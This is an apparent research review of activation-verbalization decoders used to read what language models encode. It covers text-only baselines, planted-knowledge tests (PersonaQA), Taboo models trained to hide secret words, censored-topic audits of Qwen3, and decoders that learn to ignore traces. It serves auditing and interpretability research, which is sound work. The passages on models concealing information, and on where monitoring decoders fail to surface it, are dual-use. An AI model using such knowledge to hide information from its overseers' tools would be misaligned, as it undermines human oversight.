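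A reconstruction that people can read is also easier to check than an answer alone. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) describes AVPO, a method that makes reconstruction an explicit step before answering. One model reconstructs the text from a single activation without seeing any question, and another answers questions from the reconstruction alone. On questions written from passages of up to 64 tokens, AVPO scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA decoder and 0.42 for an Activation Oracle, both retrained on the same data. The comparison somewhat favours AVPO, because the model that graded the answers also supplied the rewards used to train the reconstruction model. Before that reward training, AVPO scored 0.46, slightly below the LatentQA decoder.

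They also tested the methods on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text absent from training. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while the decoders trained on question answering did so in 87 to 99%. But AVPO also recovered the real name in only 3% of cases. A name missing from the reconstruction may still be present in the activation, because the reconstruction model may have failed to extract it.

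## Comparisons with models that see only the text

A decoder that recovers the prompt and answers from it should do about as well as a model that is given the prompt. Researchers can check this with a text-only baseline, in which an ordinary language model answers the same question from the text, without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (first version September 2025), once with the original text and once with text reconstructed from the activations.

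### Six fact-extraction tasks

Li and colleagues used six kinds of question that Pan and colleagues had used to test their decoder. Each item pairs a short text that mentions a subject with a question about one fact. For the text "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", the question is about the country of origin, and the right answer is Spain. About two thirds of the 3,636 items are about which sport an athlete plays or in which position.

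The target models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues trained a copy of each as a decoder on LatentQA. The decoder received the question and one layer's activations for every token in the text. The researchers repeated this for layers 1 to 15 and averaged the scores. The text-only baseline was the same instruction-tuned model without decoder training, given the text followed by the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens.

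They trained their decoders with Pan and colleagues' released code, changed it as little as possible, and got results consistent with the original paper. The failed reproduction in the Doc2LoRA paper is therefore more likely due to the released checkpoint or the Doc2LoRA team's set-up than to the method.

| Question | Items | Llama, decoder | Llama, text only | Ministral, decoder | Ministral, text only |
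|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
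| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, the decoder tied with the text-only baseline on Llama and did worse on Ministral. Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks do not require privileged information.

The tie on Llama depends on giving each task equal weight. The decoder led on both athlete tasks, by 0.07 and 0.08, and those tasks contain most of the items. If every item counts equally, the decoder scores about 0.71 on Llama and the baseline 0.66, while on Ministral the baseline still leads, 0.69 to 0.66. Li and colleagues mark both of the decoder's leads on Llama as statistically significant, but their marks are not entirely reliable. On the position task with Ministral, they mark a gap of 0.02 as significant but not a gap of 0.35 for Patchscopes, an untrained method, on the same 1,344 items.

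Part of the decoder's lead may come from the scoring. An instruction-tuned chat model often starts with a preamble and can reach the 20-token limit before it answers, while training on LatentQA teaches a decoder to answer directly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage. But the limit applied to all six tasks, and the Llama decoder was ahead on only two.

Patchscopes did much worse than either, averaging 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral, even though it had more chances to answer correctly. Li and colleagues patched each activation into every layer of the reading model in turn and counted the item as correct if any output contained the answer. The scores were also unstable. The Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the same experiment in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors.

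### Answering from reconstructed text

The first experiment gave the baseline the original text, which a decoder never receives. In the second, Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to support the same answers. They trained another copy of Llama as an inverter, a model that reconstructs the input text from activations. They trained it on layer 15 activations from 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, a collection of web text for search research. The code was the same as for the decoder, but the label was always the input text.

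The inverter was not trained on the fact-extraction items, but it reproduced them almost word for word. For example, it returned "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" exactly. It scored 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100.

A language model then answered each question from the reconstruction, with no access to the activations. Li and colleagues tried both the plain instruction-tuned model from the first experiment and a copy trained on LatentQA with the text in place of the activations. The copy was therefore trained on the same questions and labels as the decoder. They repeated the procedure with Ministral. The decoder scores below come from layer 15 only, to match the inverter, and the averages are unweighted.

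| Question | Llama, decoder | Llama, plain model with reconstruction | Llama, text-trained model with reconstruction | Ministral, decoder | Ministral, plain model with reconstruction | Ministral, text-trained model with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Food | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
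| Sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Li and colleagues write that inversion "always outperforms" the decoder when both use the same layer, but their figures contradict this. Given the reconstruction, plain Llama beat the decoder on currency, food and company and tied on constellations, but it lost on both athlete tasks, by 0.10 on position and 0.07 on sport. Plain Ministral also lost on position, by 0.05. The figures support the weaker claim that answering from reconstructed text is about as accurate overall as decoding.

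Errors in the reconstruction do not explain the athlete results. Given the reconstructed text, plain Llama scored within 0.01 of its original text-only result on every task, so the reconstruction kept almost everything that mattered for these questions.

Wordy answers do not obviously explain these results either. The text-trained model had learned to answer in the style of LatentQA, so the 20-token limit should have hurt it less. On Llama it scored 0.39 on the sport task, about half the plain model's 0.76, while the same training on Ministral gave 0.77. Something may have gone wrong in the Llama run. But on position, the text-trained model did worse than the plain one in both families, and the decoder beat both. The decoder may be using a position that the target has already retrieved by layer 15, or training on activations may have produced a better answering style for this question, and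 the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Li and colleagues considered whether the inverter's output might contain more than the input text, such as traces of the target's own conclusions, which would let the answering model use privileged information. They thought this unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the text exactly, and its output, with a BLEU score of 95, could contain little else. An inverter for layer 7 gave nearly the same results on Llama as the one for layer 15.

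#### With only one activation

Patchscopes reads a single activation, so Li and colleagues also trained inverters that receive only the last token's vector. For Llama's activations, the better of these inverters used T5-Base, a small, older language model, and scored only 13 BLEU. It tended to keep a sentence's structure but replace the names, as when it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

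Both are soccer grounds, so a model could still name the right sport. Given such reconstructions, plain Llama answered 49% of the sport questions correctly, compared with 16% for Patchscopes reading the same layer. Llama scored only 5% on constellations, where the answer depends on the exact name. A rough reconstruction can therefore be enough when a question has few plausible answers.

Zhao and colleagues later got stronger results from one activation with their method AVPO, which reconstructs the text before answering. AVPO outscored a LatentQA decoder on Llama and also on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, where it scored 0.59 to the decoder's 0.52. An inverter built on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, instead of on a copy of the target, scored 0.62 on Llama's activations. These leads again depended on the reward training, and the questions came from the passages themselves, so the text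 necessarily contained the answers.

### What a tie with the baseline means

These experiments show that a model can do well on the six tasks from the text alone, so a high score is no evidence that a decoder reads anything the target model inferred from the text. The experiments do not show that decoders reconstruct the text and answer from it. An inverter shows that this is possible, but a decoder could reach the same score by finding "basketball" directly in the activations.

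Two methods with the same average accuracy may answer different questions correctly. If each is right on 64% of items, the share that both get right could be anywhere from 28% to 64%. Li and colleagues report how often each method was right but not how often the two gave the same answer. Even frequent matches would be ambiguous, because the decoder and the baseline start from the same weights and probably lack many of the same facts about athletes and stars.

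The text-only baseline is the same model as the target, so when it processes a text about LeBron James, it computes essentially the same activations and can use them to answer. The target's activations are unlikely to hold a fact about him that the baseline cannot produce. Even a decoder that read the target's retrieved answers perfectly would roughly tie with the baseline. This makes Li and colleagues' expectation questionable. They expected a decoder that used privileged information to score higher than the baseline, since the decoder and the baseline have the same underlying parameters.

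The tie matters under the paper's definition, which excludes anything someone could learn by prompting the target. The text-only baseline prompts the target, and it produced these facts about as reliably as the decoder did.

Some individual answers look like reconstruction. In one example, the target's text was a phrase about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the question asked for the official currency. The decoder repeated the input, replying that the official currency of New Zealand is "the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". A model that had retrieved the currency would more likely have said the New Zealand dollar, as the decoder did when asked for the "monetary unit" instead. This is a single example, and Li and colleagues did not count how often the decoder repeated its input.

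A decoder can fail to recover the input text from activations even when that text is enough to answer the question. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations and tested it on the same six tasks. The decoder scored between 0 and 0.20, while Ministral scored between 0.45 and 0.85 when given the text. For the paella item, the decoder answered Japan. It gave reasonable answers on examples like those in LatentQA, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have fixed the problem.

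Other fields have had the same problem. In visual question answering, where a model receives an image and a question about it, researchers found that models could answer many of the questions without using the image. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Goyal and colleagues on this problem, and a 2018 study of how much reading the popular reading-comprehension tests require. In both cases, models could pass a test that seemed to measure their use of one input by relying on another.

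A text-only baseline is only roughly parallel to a model that answers without the image, because the baseline has the target's entire input while the model is missing information it was meant to have. A decoder that receives the question but no activations would be a closer equivalent.

### Censored topics

Jakkli and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. Their case study used Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models have information about politically sensitive events but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. A decoder that could extract the withheld facts from Qwen3's activations would be useful for auditing, and an Activation Oracle for Qwen3 was publicly available.

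The researchers gave Qwen three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The decoder answered questions about what Qwen was hiding. It always distinguished the sensitive topics from banal ones, which the researchers considered a low bar.

An ordinary copy of Qwen that was given only the transcript and asked the same questions did about as well as the decoder on most prompts. On Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, it described the withheld information in more detail than the decoder did.

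Without injected activations, the decoder revealed censored information more readily than it had before fine-tuning. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes gave better answers than with the real activations. The decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already contains the history, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it less likely to withhold that information. A question about whether the model is hiding information on organ harvesting also reveals the topic.

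In this case the decoder did not need to reconstruct the prompt. Jakkli and colleagues treat answers from the decoder's own weights as a separate confound from text inversion, and recommend running decoders without activations as a standard check. Three prompts are too few to measure the size of the effect, but they show that a correct and detailed answer about a censored event may not depend on the activations at all.

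Other questions do depend on activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a decoder that uses a trained adapter to convert activations from one model into input for another. The decoder performed poorly with a randomly initialized adapter, as did the base model with no training. Training the decoder's weights while leaving the adapter untrained helped on classification questions, perhaps because the decoder learned which answers were common. It helped much less when the decoder had to retrieve a fact from the text or summarise it.

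That ablation rules out general knowledge as the only source of the answers. It doesn't rule out input reconstruction, because a decoder also needs the activations to reconstruct the text.

### An unpublished baseline

In both plain-text comparisons, the decoder has been trained on many thousands of questions and labels that the ordinary model has not seen. In a footnote to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe trying to remove this difference by training a model on the same objective as the decoder but giving it text instead of activations. The text was everything in the target's context up to the point where the activations came from.

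They reasoned that because the decoder is a copy of the target, another copy that processes the same text can compute the same activations internally. This text-only baseline performed similarly to the decoder. But they ran it only once, early in a short project, and published no scores. They write that they are too uncertain about the result to offer it as strong evidence.

By their account, if firmer evidence showed that the text-trained model matched the decoder on every task, decoders would offer no advantage for monitoring, because the person monitoring a model usually has the text anyway. Decoders could still help with interpretability, for example to find out whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information, or to audit a model that differs from the decoder.

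The nearest published equivalent is the text-trained model in Li and colleagues' second experiment. They tested it on reconstructions of the input, but the reconstructions were so accurate that this should make little difference. The decoder did slightly better, averaging 0.61 to the text-trained model's 0.54 on Llama and 0.63 to 0.60 on Ministral, but most of the Llama gap comes from the suspicious score of 0.39 on the sport task. The published and unpublished results together don't settle whether activations add anything when training is equal.

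### What a fair baseline must receive

The right comparison depends on the claim researchers want to test. Each model in the table below lacks something the decoder has, and a tie with the decoder means something different for each one.

| Comparison model | What it receives | What a tie with the decoder would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder without activations | The question | The question and the decoder's own knowledge are enough |
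| An unrelated model | The full text and the question | The text and general knowledge are enough |
| The target model, prompted directly | The full text and the question | Asking the target works as well as reading its activations |
| A copy of the target, trained on the decoder's questions and labels | The full text and the question | Activations add nothing for someone who has the text and can train such a model |

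The text-only baseline has to see everything the target model had processed when it computed the last activation in the window, and nothing after it. If the decoder receives activations for the last five words of a long conversation, a baseline that sees only those five words is too weak, because the activations can contain information about an instruction given at the start. The baseline would be too strong if it also saw later text, which might contain the reply the decoder has to predict.

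Comparing a decoder that receives one activation with a model that reads the whole text is also unfair to the decoder, because the result partly reflects how much information each has. Bauer and colleagues found that window size determined which of the two did better on a test about why a model is about to revise its reasoning. They recommend testing several window sizes and using at least 20 tokens for such comparisons.

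Besides affecting accuracy, training teaches a decoder to give short answers in the expected format. In the Qwen case, it also seems to have made the decoder less reluctant to discuss certain subjects. An ordinary chat model might be able to answer a question but still score zero because it refuses or reaches the length limit first. Researchers who can't train the text-only model on the same questions can at least give it examples of the format and allow longer answers.

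The decoder and the text-only model should get the same number of attempts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Patchscopes got one attempt for each layer of the reading model, while the text-only model got one in total. When they gave the text-only model as many attempts as Patchscopes, in a test with invented people from their PersonaQA dataset, most of Patchscopes' apparent advantage disappeared.

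The wording of the question also affects the results. Four harmless rephrasings lowered the Llama decoder's accuracy by 0.044 on average, more than the gap between the decoder and plain Llama in the second experiment. One rephrasing of the food question reduced the decoder's score by as much as 60%. Misleading wording had a worse effect. When the question about the New Zealand coin added that the currency "must be" the shekel, the decoder agreed. Because a single phrasing can decide a close comparison, researchers need to try several on both models. For yes/no questions, Bauer and colleagues also advise against relying on plain accuracy, because decoders built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. They instead compare the scores the decoder assigns to "Yes" and "No", which can reveal a difference between two cases even when the decoder answers "No" to both.

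Even a well-designed text-only baseline is of limited use when the text contains the answer or the baseline can supply it from general knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing on models with secrets that are absent from the prompt, because a text-only model without the target's special training should fail these tests.

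## Tests with knowledge planted in the target model's weights

Researchers can rule out input reconstruction by asking the decoder about something the prompt doesn't contain. They invent some facts, fine-tune the target model on them, and run it on a prompt that mentions none of them. They then give the activations to the decoder, which wasn't fine-tuned on these facts, and ask it about one of them.

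### Three versions of PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset for this test in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The dataset describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B on the resulting 36,000 texts. In the test, the target model processes only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". A decoder trained on LatentQA then completes a phrase about that person's country of origin or favourite sport.

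The versions differ in how well a person's name predicts the facts about them. In the correlated version, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers kept the names but reassigned the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. Someone who guesses from the name will usually be wrong, although a common answer will sometimes be right by luck. In the fantasy version, the words themselves are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

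The table shows the results for Llama. The text-only baseline is an instruction-tuned Llama that receives the name and the question.

| Attribute | Correlated, text only | Correlated, decoder | Shuffled, decoder | Shuffled, decoder scored against the original facts | Fantasy, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
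| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

On the correlated version, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only baseline. On the shuffled version, its score fell to 3%, even though the names, possible answers and training procedure were the same. This drop weakens the evidence that the decoder read planted knowledge from the activations on the correlated version.

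The fifth column shows what the decoder output instead. Li and colleagues compared its answers about the shuffled model with the original facts, which that model had never been trained on. The decoder output the original country 94% of the time. For Mohammad Aziz, it would typically have output Pakistan, although the target had been trained on 500 texts that placed him in France.

Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder relied on its own knowledge of the world. It could have recovered the name from the activations and guessed a country that suited it. But the activations themselves may still have linked the name to Pakistan, because the target learned such associations from ordinary text before it was fine-tuned, and a few hundred biographies may not have erased them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both models learned the same associations in the same way. Under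 either explanation, the planted facts had no visible effect on the answers.

Ministral showed the same pattern more strongly. Its decoder scored 1.00 on country in the correlated version, 0.01 in the shuffled version and zero on everything in the fantasy version. The text-only baseline scored only 0.03 on country in the correlated version, mostly because it refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on conversation. A researcher who ran only the correlated version would have seen the decoder beat the baseline by 97 percentage points and might have credited the whole gap to the activations.

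Li and colleagues also tested their inverter, which reconstructs the prompt so that another model can answer from it. Given activations for the whole prompt, it scored exactly the same as the text-only baseline on every attribute of the correlated version, close to zero on the shuffled version and zero on the fantasy version. These scores confirm that the prompt does not contain the planted facts.

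### Why the decoder may have scored zero

The fine-tuned Llama had learned many of the fantasy facts, so the zeros on that version are not due to a failure to learn. It produced the right country 86% of the time and the right music genre 92% of the time when prompted with a name and the start of a sentence, such as "is from". Its lowest score was 50%, on board games. Llama without the fine-tuning scored zero in every category. The published check covers only the fantasy version, so it's less certain how well the target learned the shuffled facts.

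The target model can know a fact when prompted for it without having that fact in its activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna". That sentence doesn't mention sport, so the target may retrieve "Zephyrball" only when it has to write about the person's hobbies. In that case, the activations given to the decoder didn't contain the fact.

The fantasy version also requires the decoder to produce words it has never seen. Even if the activations clearly represented the answer, the decoder would have to turn an unfamiliar pattern into the exact spelling of "Zephyrball". A score of zero there is therefore weaker evidence than the 3% score on country in the shuffled version, where the decoder had already seen all the words it needed.

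In the Llama experiment, Li and colleagues planted the facts in the base model, the version before instruction tuning, but they seem to have reused the decoder they had trained on activations from the instruction-tuned version. This mismatch could explain some of the failure. It probably wasn't decisive, because the decoder for Ministral, which has no public base model and so should not have had the mismatch, failed in the same way.

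### When the decoder knows facts that the target does not

If a decoder relies on its own knowledge, it should be able to state facts that the target never learned. To test this, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained a decoder on texts about 160 of these people before training it on LatentQA.

They first used this decoder on a target trained on all 200 people, and tested it on the 40 that the decoder had not been trained on. For comparison, they trained a linear probe to predict each attribute from the target's activation at the last token of the name prompt. In the reverse test, they gave the same decoder activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of the 200.

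| Attribute | Target knows the facts, linear probe | Target knows the facts, decoder | Target does not know the facts, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Scores in the reverse test should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero, because the target had no such facts to read. But a decoder that has learned the ten possible foods and always names one of them will be right about 10% of the time if the foods are equally common, and more often if some are more common and it picks one of those. With only 40 people in a test, luck alone could push a 10% guesser to around 20%.

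By that standard, the score of 0.12 on country is about what guessing would produce. Four other attributes score moderately above guessing, at 0.23 to 0.28, and only food, at 0.45, scores far above it. The decoder does seem to have added something of its own, but less than comparing its scores with zero would suggest.

The decoder also wasn't simply repeating facts from its own training. Before its LatentQA training, it could complete facts about the people it had been trained on with 97% accuracy for sport and 93% for food, but in the reverse test it scored only 0.26 on sport. It may have failed to recover the unfamiliar names from the activations, or the LatentQA training may have made the facts harder to retrieve.

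The most useful result is that the decoder did no worse when the target had not been trained on the planted facts. It averaged 0.24 with a target trained on them and 0.27 in the reverse test, where the target was not. The interpretation depends on which names the reverse test used. Li and colleagues describe them as names the decoder had been trained on, in which case it could partly rely on memory. If they were instead the 40 held-out names, neither model had been trained on the answers, and 0.27 is about what guessing achieves on this dataset. Guessing would also account for the 0.24 and most of the probe's 0.25.

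Li and colleagues suggest that a decoder may have to train on the same data as its target to describe the target well. The first test doesn't quite show this, because the decoder's training data didn't include the 40 people in the test. The decoder had learned the fantasy world's vocabulary, which is enough for it to guess reasonably where it would otherwise be certain to score zero. A test like this therefore needs a control in which the target lacks the knowledge.

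### Activation Oracles on shuffled facts

Karvonen and colleagues responded to these results by building their own version of PersonaQA, with guidance from the original authors. They used only shuffled facts, so that guessing from a person's name would not help but the answers would still be words that every model knows. Their dataset has 100 people and 500 texts about each. One person, Ahmed Hassan, comes from Italy and likes jollof rice.

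They fine-tuned their three open-weight models on these texts and again used prompts of the form "My name is Ahmed Hassan". They had trained the decoders only on activations from the original models. Accuracy on open-ended questions was about 5% without any decoder training. It rose as they added datasets to the training mixture, reaching about 14% with all of them.

The decoder reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the choice of training mixture made no measurable difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently, or that its results differ from those of the open-weight models because of how they trained its decoder. For example, they retrained all the decoder's weights and used activations from only one layer. The evidence that more varied training data makes a decoder better at finding planted facts therefore comes from the open-weight models,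 not from Haiku.

Both scores are hard to explain by input reconstruction. A decoder that recovered the name Ahmed Hassan and guessed from it would say he comes from Egypt, which is wrong. Guessing common answers could explain some of the 14%. Many answers in this dataset apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of them would score 3 to 5%, but answers such as popular sports may be more common. Training could also have raised the score by teaching the decoder to give short, typical answers. Giving the decoder one person's activations and scoring its answers against another person's facts would show how much of the improvement comes from guessing.

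How well the fine-tuned models recalled the planted facts also depended on the type of question. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gets 50%. A model that can say which sport Maria Silva likes, but not whether she likes hockey, may have learned to produce the fact only in a certain kind of text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore doubt that the activations represent the facts robustly, and consider it unclear what score even an ideal decoder could reach. They had too few examples of each answer to train a probe, and cite the 25% that Li and colleagues achieved with a probe on their own related dataset.

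On the yes/no questions, the decoders for Llama and Qwen did better than the fine-tuned models themselves. This surprised Karvonen and colleagues, who suggest that a decoder may reach information that the target can't reliably use in that format. But the result is weak evidence of privileged information in the strict sense, because prompting the target with an open-ended question yields the same fact more than 80% of the time.

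### One text, three secret words

PersonaQA tests whether a decoder gets a particular fact right. Researchers have also run a more direct test, keeping the text the same and changing only the model. They used models trained to play Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a word without saying it. Each model has its own secret word.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used four publicly released decoders of a different type, called natural language autoencoders. This type of decoder describes an activation in a short paragraph, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four target models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and applied the decoders without further training.

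The three copies of each target received identical prompts that asked for the secret word and contained none of the three copies' secret words. At token positions where the text was the same for all three copies, 12% to 25% of the descriptions named the secret word of the copy that produced the activation. At most 2.8% named another copy's word, and none did for Gemma-3-27B.

One prompt asked for the secret word as a one-word answer. At one position in that prompt, the decoder for Gemma-3-12B described moon trivia for one copy of the model, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow, ice and weather vocabulary for the third. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that text inversion cannot explain this, since the same text led to three different answers. Their conclusion holds for the secret word, but the rest of each description is less reliable because it presents the moon or the ship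 as a topic of the text, which mentions neither.

This result doesn't directly apply to decoders trained on questions and answers, but Karvonen and colleagues have comparable evidence. They tested their decoders on 20 Taboo models with different secret words, using prompts that didn't reveal the word. A decoder that relied only on the text couldn't tell these models apart, so it could be right for only about 5% of them. A decoder trained on LatentQA alone scored 4.4% when it received activations for the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

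A decoder trained on labels written from the text can therefore pick up something other than the text. But the researchers could tell this position worked better only because they already knew the secret words. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor without the answers would find it difficult to choose the position this way.

### How narrow fine-tuning leaves traces

A Taboo secret may be unusually easy to decode. Every game in the training data involves the same word, so fine-tuning can shift the model's activations towards that word regardless of the prompt. A decoder would then only have to detect that shift. The shuffled version of PersonaQA is harder because the decoder has to find which of 600 facts belongs to a particular name. This may partly explain why decoders have done better on Taboo, even with far less information in the prompt, than on PersonaQA.

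Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, looked for such traces in 20 Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B, which between them concealed the words leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. Half of the models gave hints, and half refused to help. For each group of models, the researchers averaged the activations over a set of prompts, subtracted the original model's average, and used the model's output layer to convert the difference into a score for each word in its vocabulary.

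When the cooperative models were giving hints, the secret word ranked near the top. For refusals and unrelated requests, it was harder to find, and in some cases it ranked little better than it did with shuffled labels. A linear classifier identified the secret word almost perfectly even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But the classifier's training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so it may have learned to recognize each model by some other trace of its fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore interpret the result as evidence of a persistent trace, not that the model was using the word.

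As a precaution, researchers can mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data. In the Taboo models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, 90% of the data was general chat. This should weaken the trace, but Bersia and Gaintseva found that the secret word still stood out while the model gave hints, even when half of their data was ordinary conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that their test models differ from the originals in only a few respects, while companies' training changes real models in many ways at once. Success with a planted secret shows that a decoder can read information missing from the prompt, but it may overstate how well the decoder would do on a subtler change.

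### Decoders that learn not to name a word

A decoder's failure on these tests can also be misleading. Bersia and Gaintseva expected that a decoder trained on activations from a Taboo model would become especially good at identifying that model's secret word, but they found the opposite.

One experiment compared three kinds of decoder. The first was trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, as Activation Oracles normally are. The second was trained on activations from a Taboo model that concealed the same word as the model under test, and the third on activations from a Taboo model that concealed a different word. All the decoders were trained on the same questions and labels, so only the source of the activations differed. In the test, each decoder received activations from the tokens of a Taboo model's reply and had to name the secret word.

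The table gives the results for cooperative models fine-tuned on Taboo data alone. A looser measure also counted answers that Claude Sonnet judged close in meaning to the secret word.

| Decoder's training activations | Named the exact word | Exact word or close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

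The high score in the first row is not strong evidence against reconstruction on its own, because some of the replies were hints, and a decoder that recovered a good hint could work out the word as a human player would. The comparison between rows is more informative because all three decoders had access to the same replies.

Training a decoder on any Taboo model lowered its score, but training it on one with the same word as the target lowered it much more. This extra drop was specific to the word. When Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned a target to conceal both "leaf" and "moon", the decoder trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The decoder trained on a moon model did the reverse. For targets that refused to give hints, all the decoders did worse and their scores were closer together.

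The decoder rarely produced the secret word, but its activations still encoded it. Probes on those activations at layer 33 of 36 identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from chance. The word's rank among the possible outputs fell sharply in the later layers. Removing the fine-tuned changes from layers 18 to 23 of the decoder partly restored its probability of naming the word, while removing them from early layers did not help. The decoder was often confident in its wrong answer, so an auditor could not have relied on its confidence to spot the errors.

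The labels are a likely explanation, although the experiments don't test it directly. A decoder trained on a leaf model repeatedly receives activations that carry a trace of "leaf". But the questions are about personas, film reviews and passages from web pages, and hardly any of the labels mention leaves. Whenever the trace makes the decoder more likely to output "leaf", the loss goes up, so the decoder learns to ignore the trace.

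Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one underlying model and five words, so it's unclear how far the effect extends. The effect can't explain the failures on PersonaQA, because those decoders had never trained on activations from a model with the planted facts. But it shows that a decoder's wrong answer is poor evidence that the activations lack the right answer.

The same process could affect a decoder trained in the ordinary way. If the original target has a trait that affects its activations in every context, and the labels never mention that trait, the decoder may learn to ignore it. Tests with planted knowledge would not reveal this, because they cover only changes made to the target after the decoder was trained.

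## Tests where the visible words cannot give the answer

Tests with planted facts require altering the target model, but an auditor more often wants to know what an unaltered model is doing with a particular text. To test decoders on this, researchers choose an activation window whose words don't reveal the answer, so the decoder has to get it from something else in the activations. That could be a result the target model computed, but it could also be earlier text that attention has carried into the window.

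### Hidden personas

Pan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A system prompt told the model to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character, and the user then asked for something ordinary, such as a sentence containing the word "antidote". The decoder received only the activations from the user's message. The 25 easy personas were a mix of fictional characters, scientists and politicians, while the 25 hard ones were all scientists. None of them appeared in the decoder's training data.

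The researchers asked the decoder what the assistant was best known for or, for the hard personas, what its most famous discovery was. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answer to choose the most likely persona. For comparison, GPT-4 also tried to identify the persona from the dialogue, including Llama's reply but not the system prompt. When a method got a persona wrong, it tried again with another dialogue added to its context.

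The decoder beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points on the hard personas and by 2.7 on the easy ones. Both figures are whole multiples of 1/75, which would fit three runs over 25 personas. If so, the decoder led by 14 of 75 attempts on the hard personas and by only 2 on the easy ones. SelfIE, the untrained method, trailed the decoder by at least 76 points on both sets.

In one example, Llama was playing Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and wrote a sentence about a codebreaker who finds an antidote to the encryption. GPT-4 couldn't tell from that sentence whether the persona was Shannon or Alan Turing, since both worked on codes. The decoder answered that the assistant's most famous discovery was "developing information theory and entropy".

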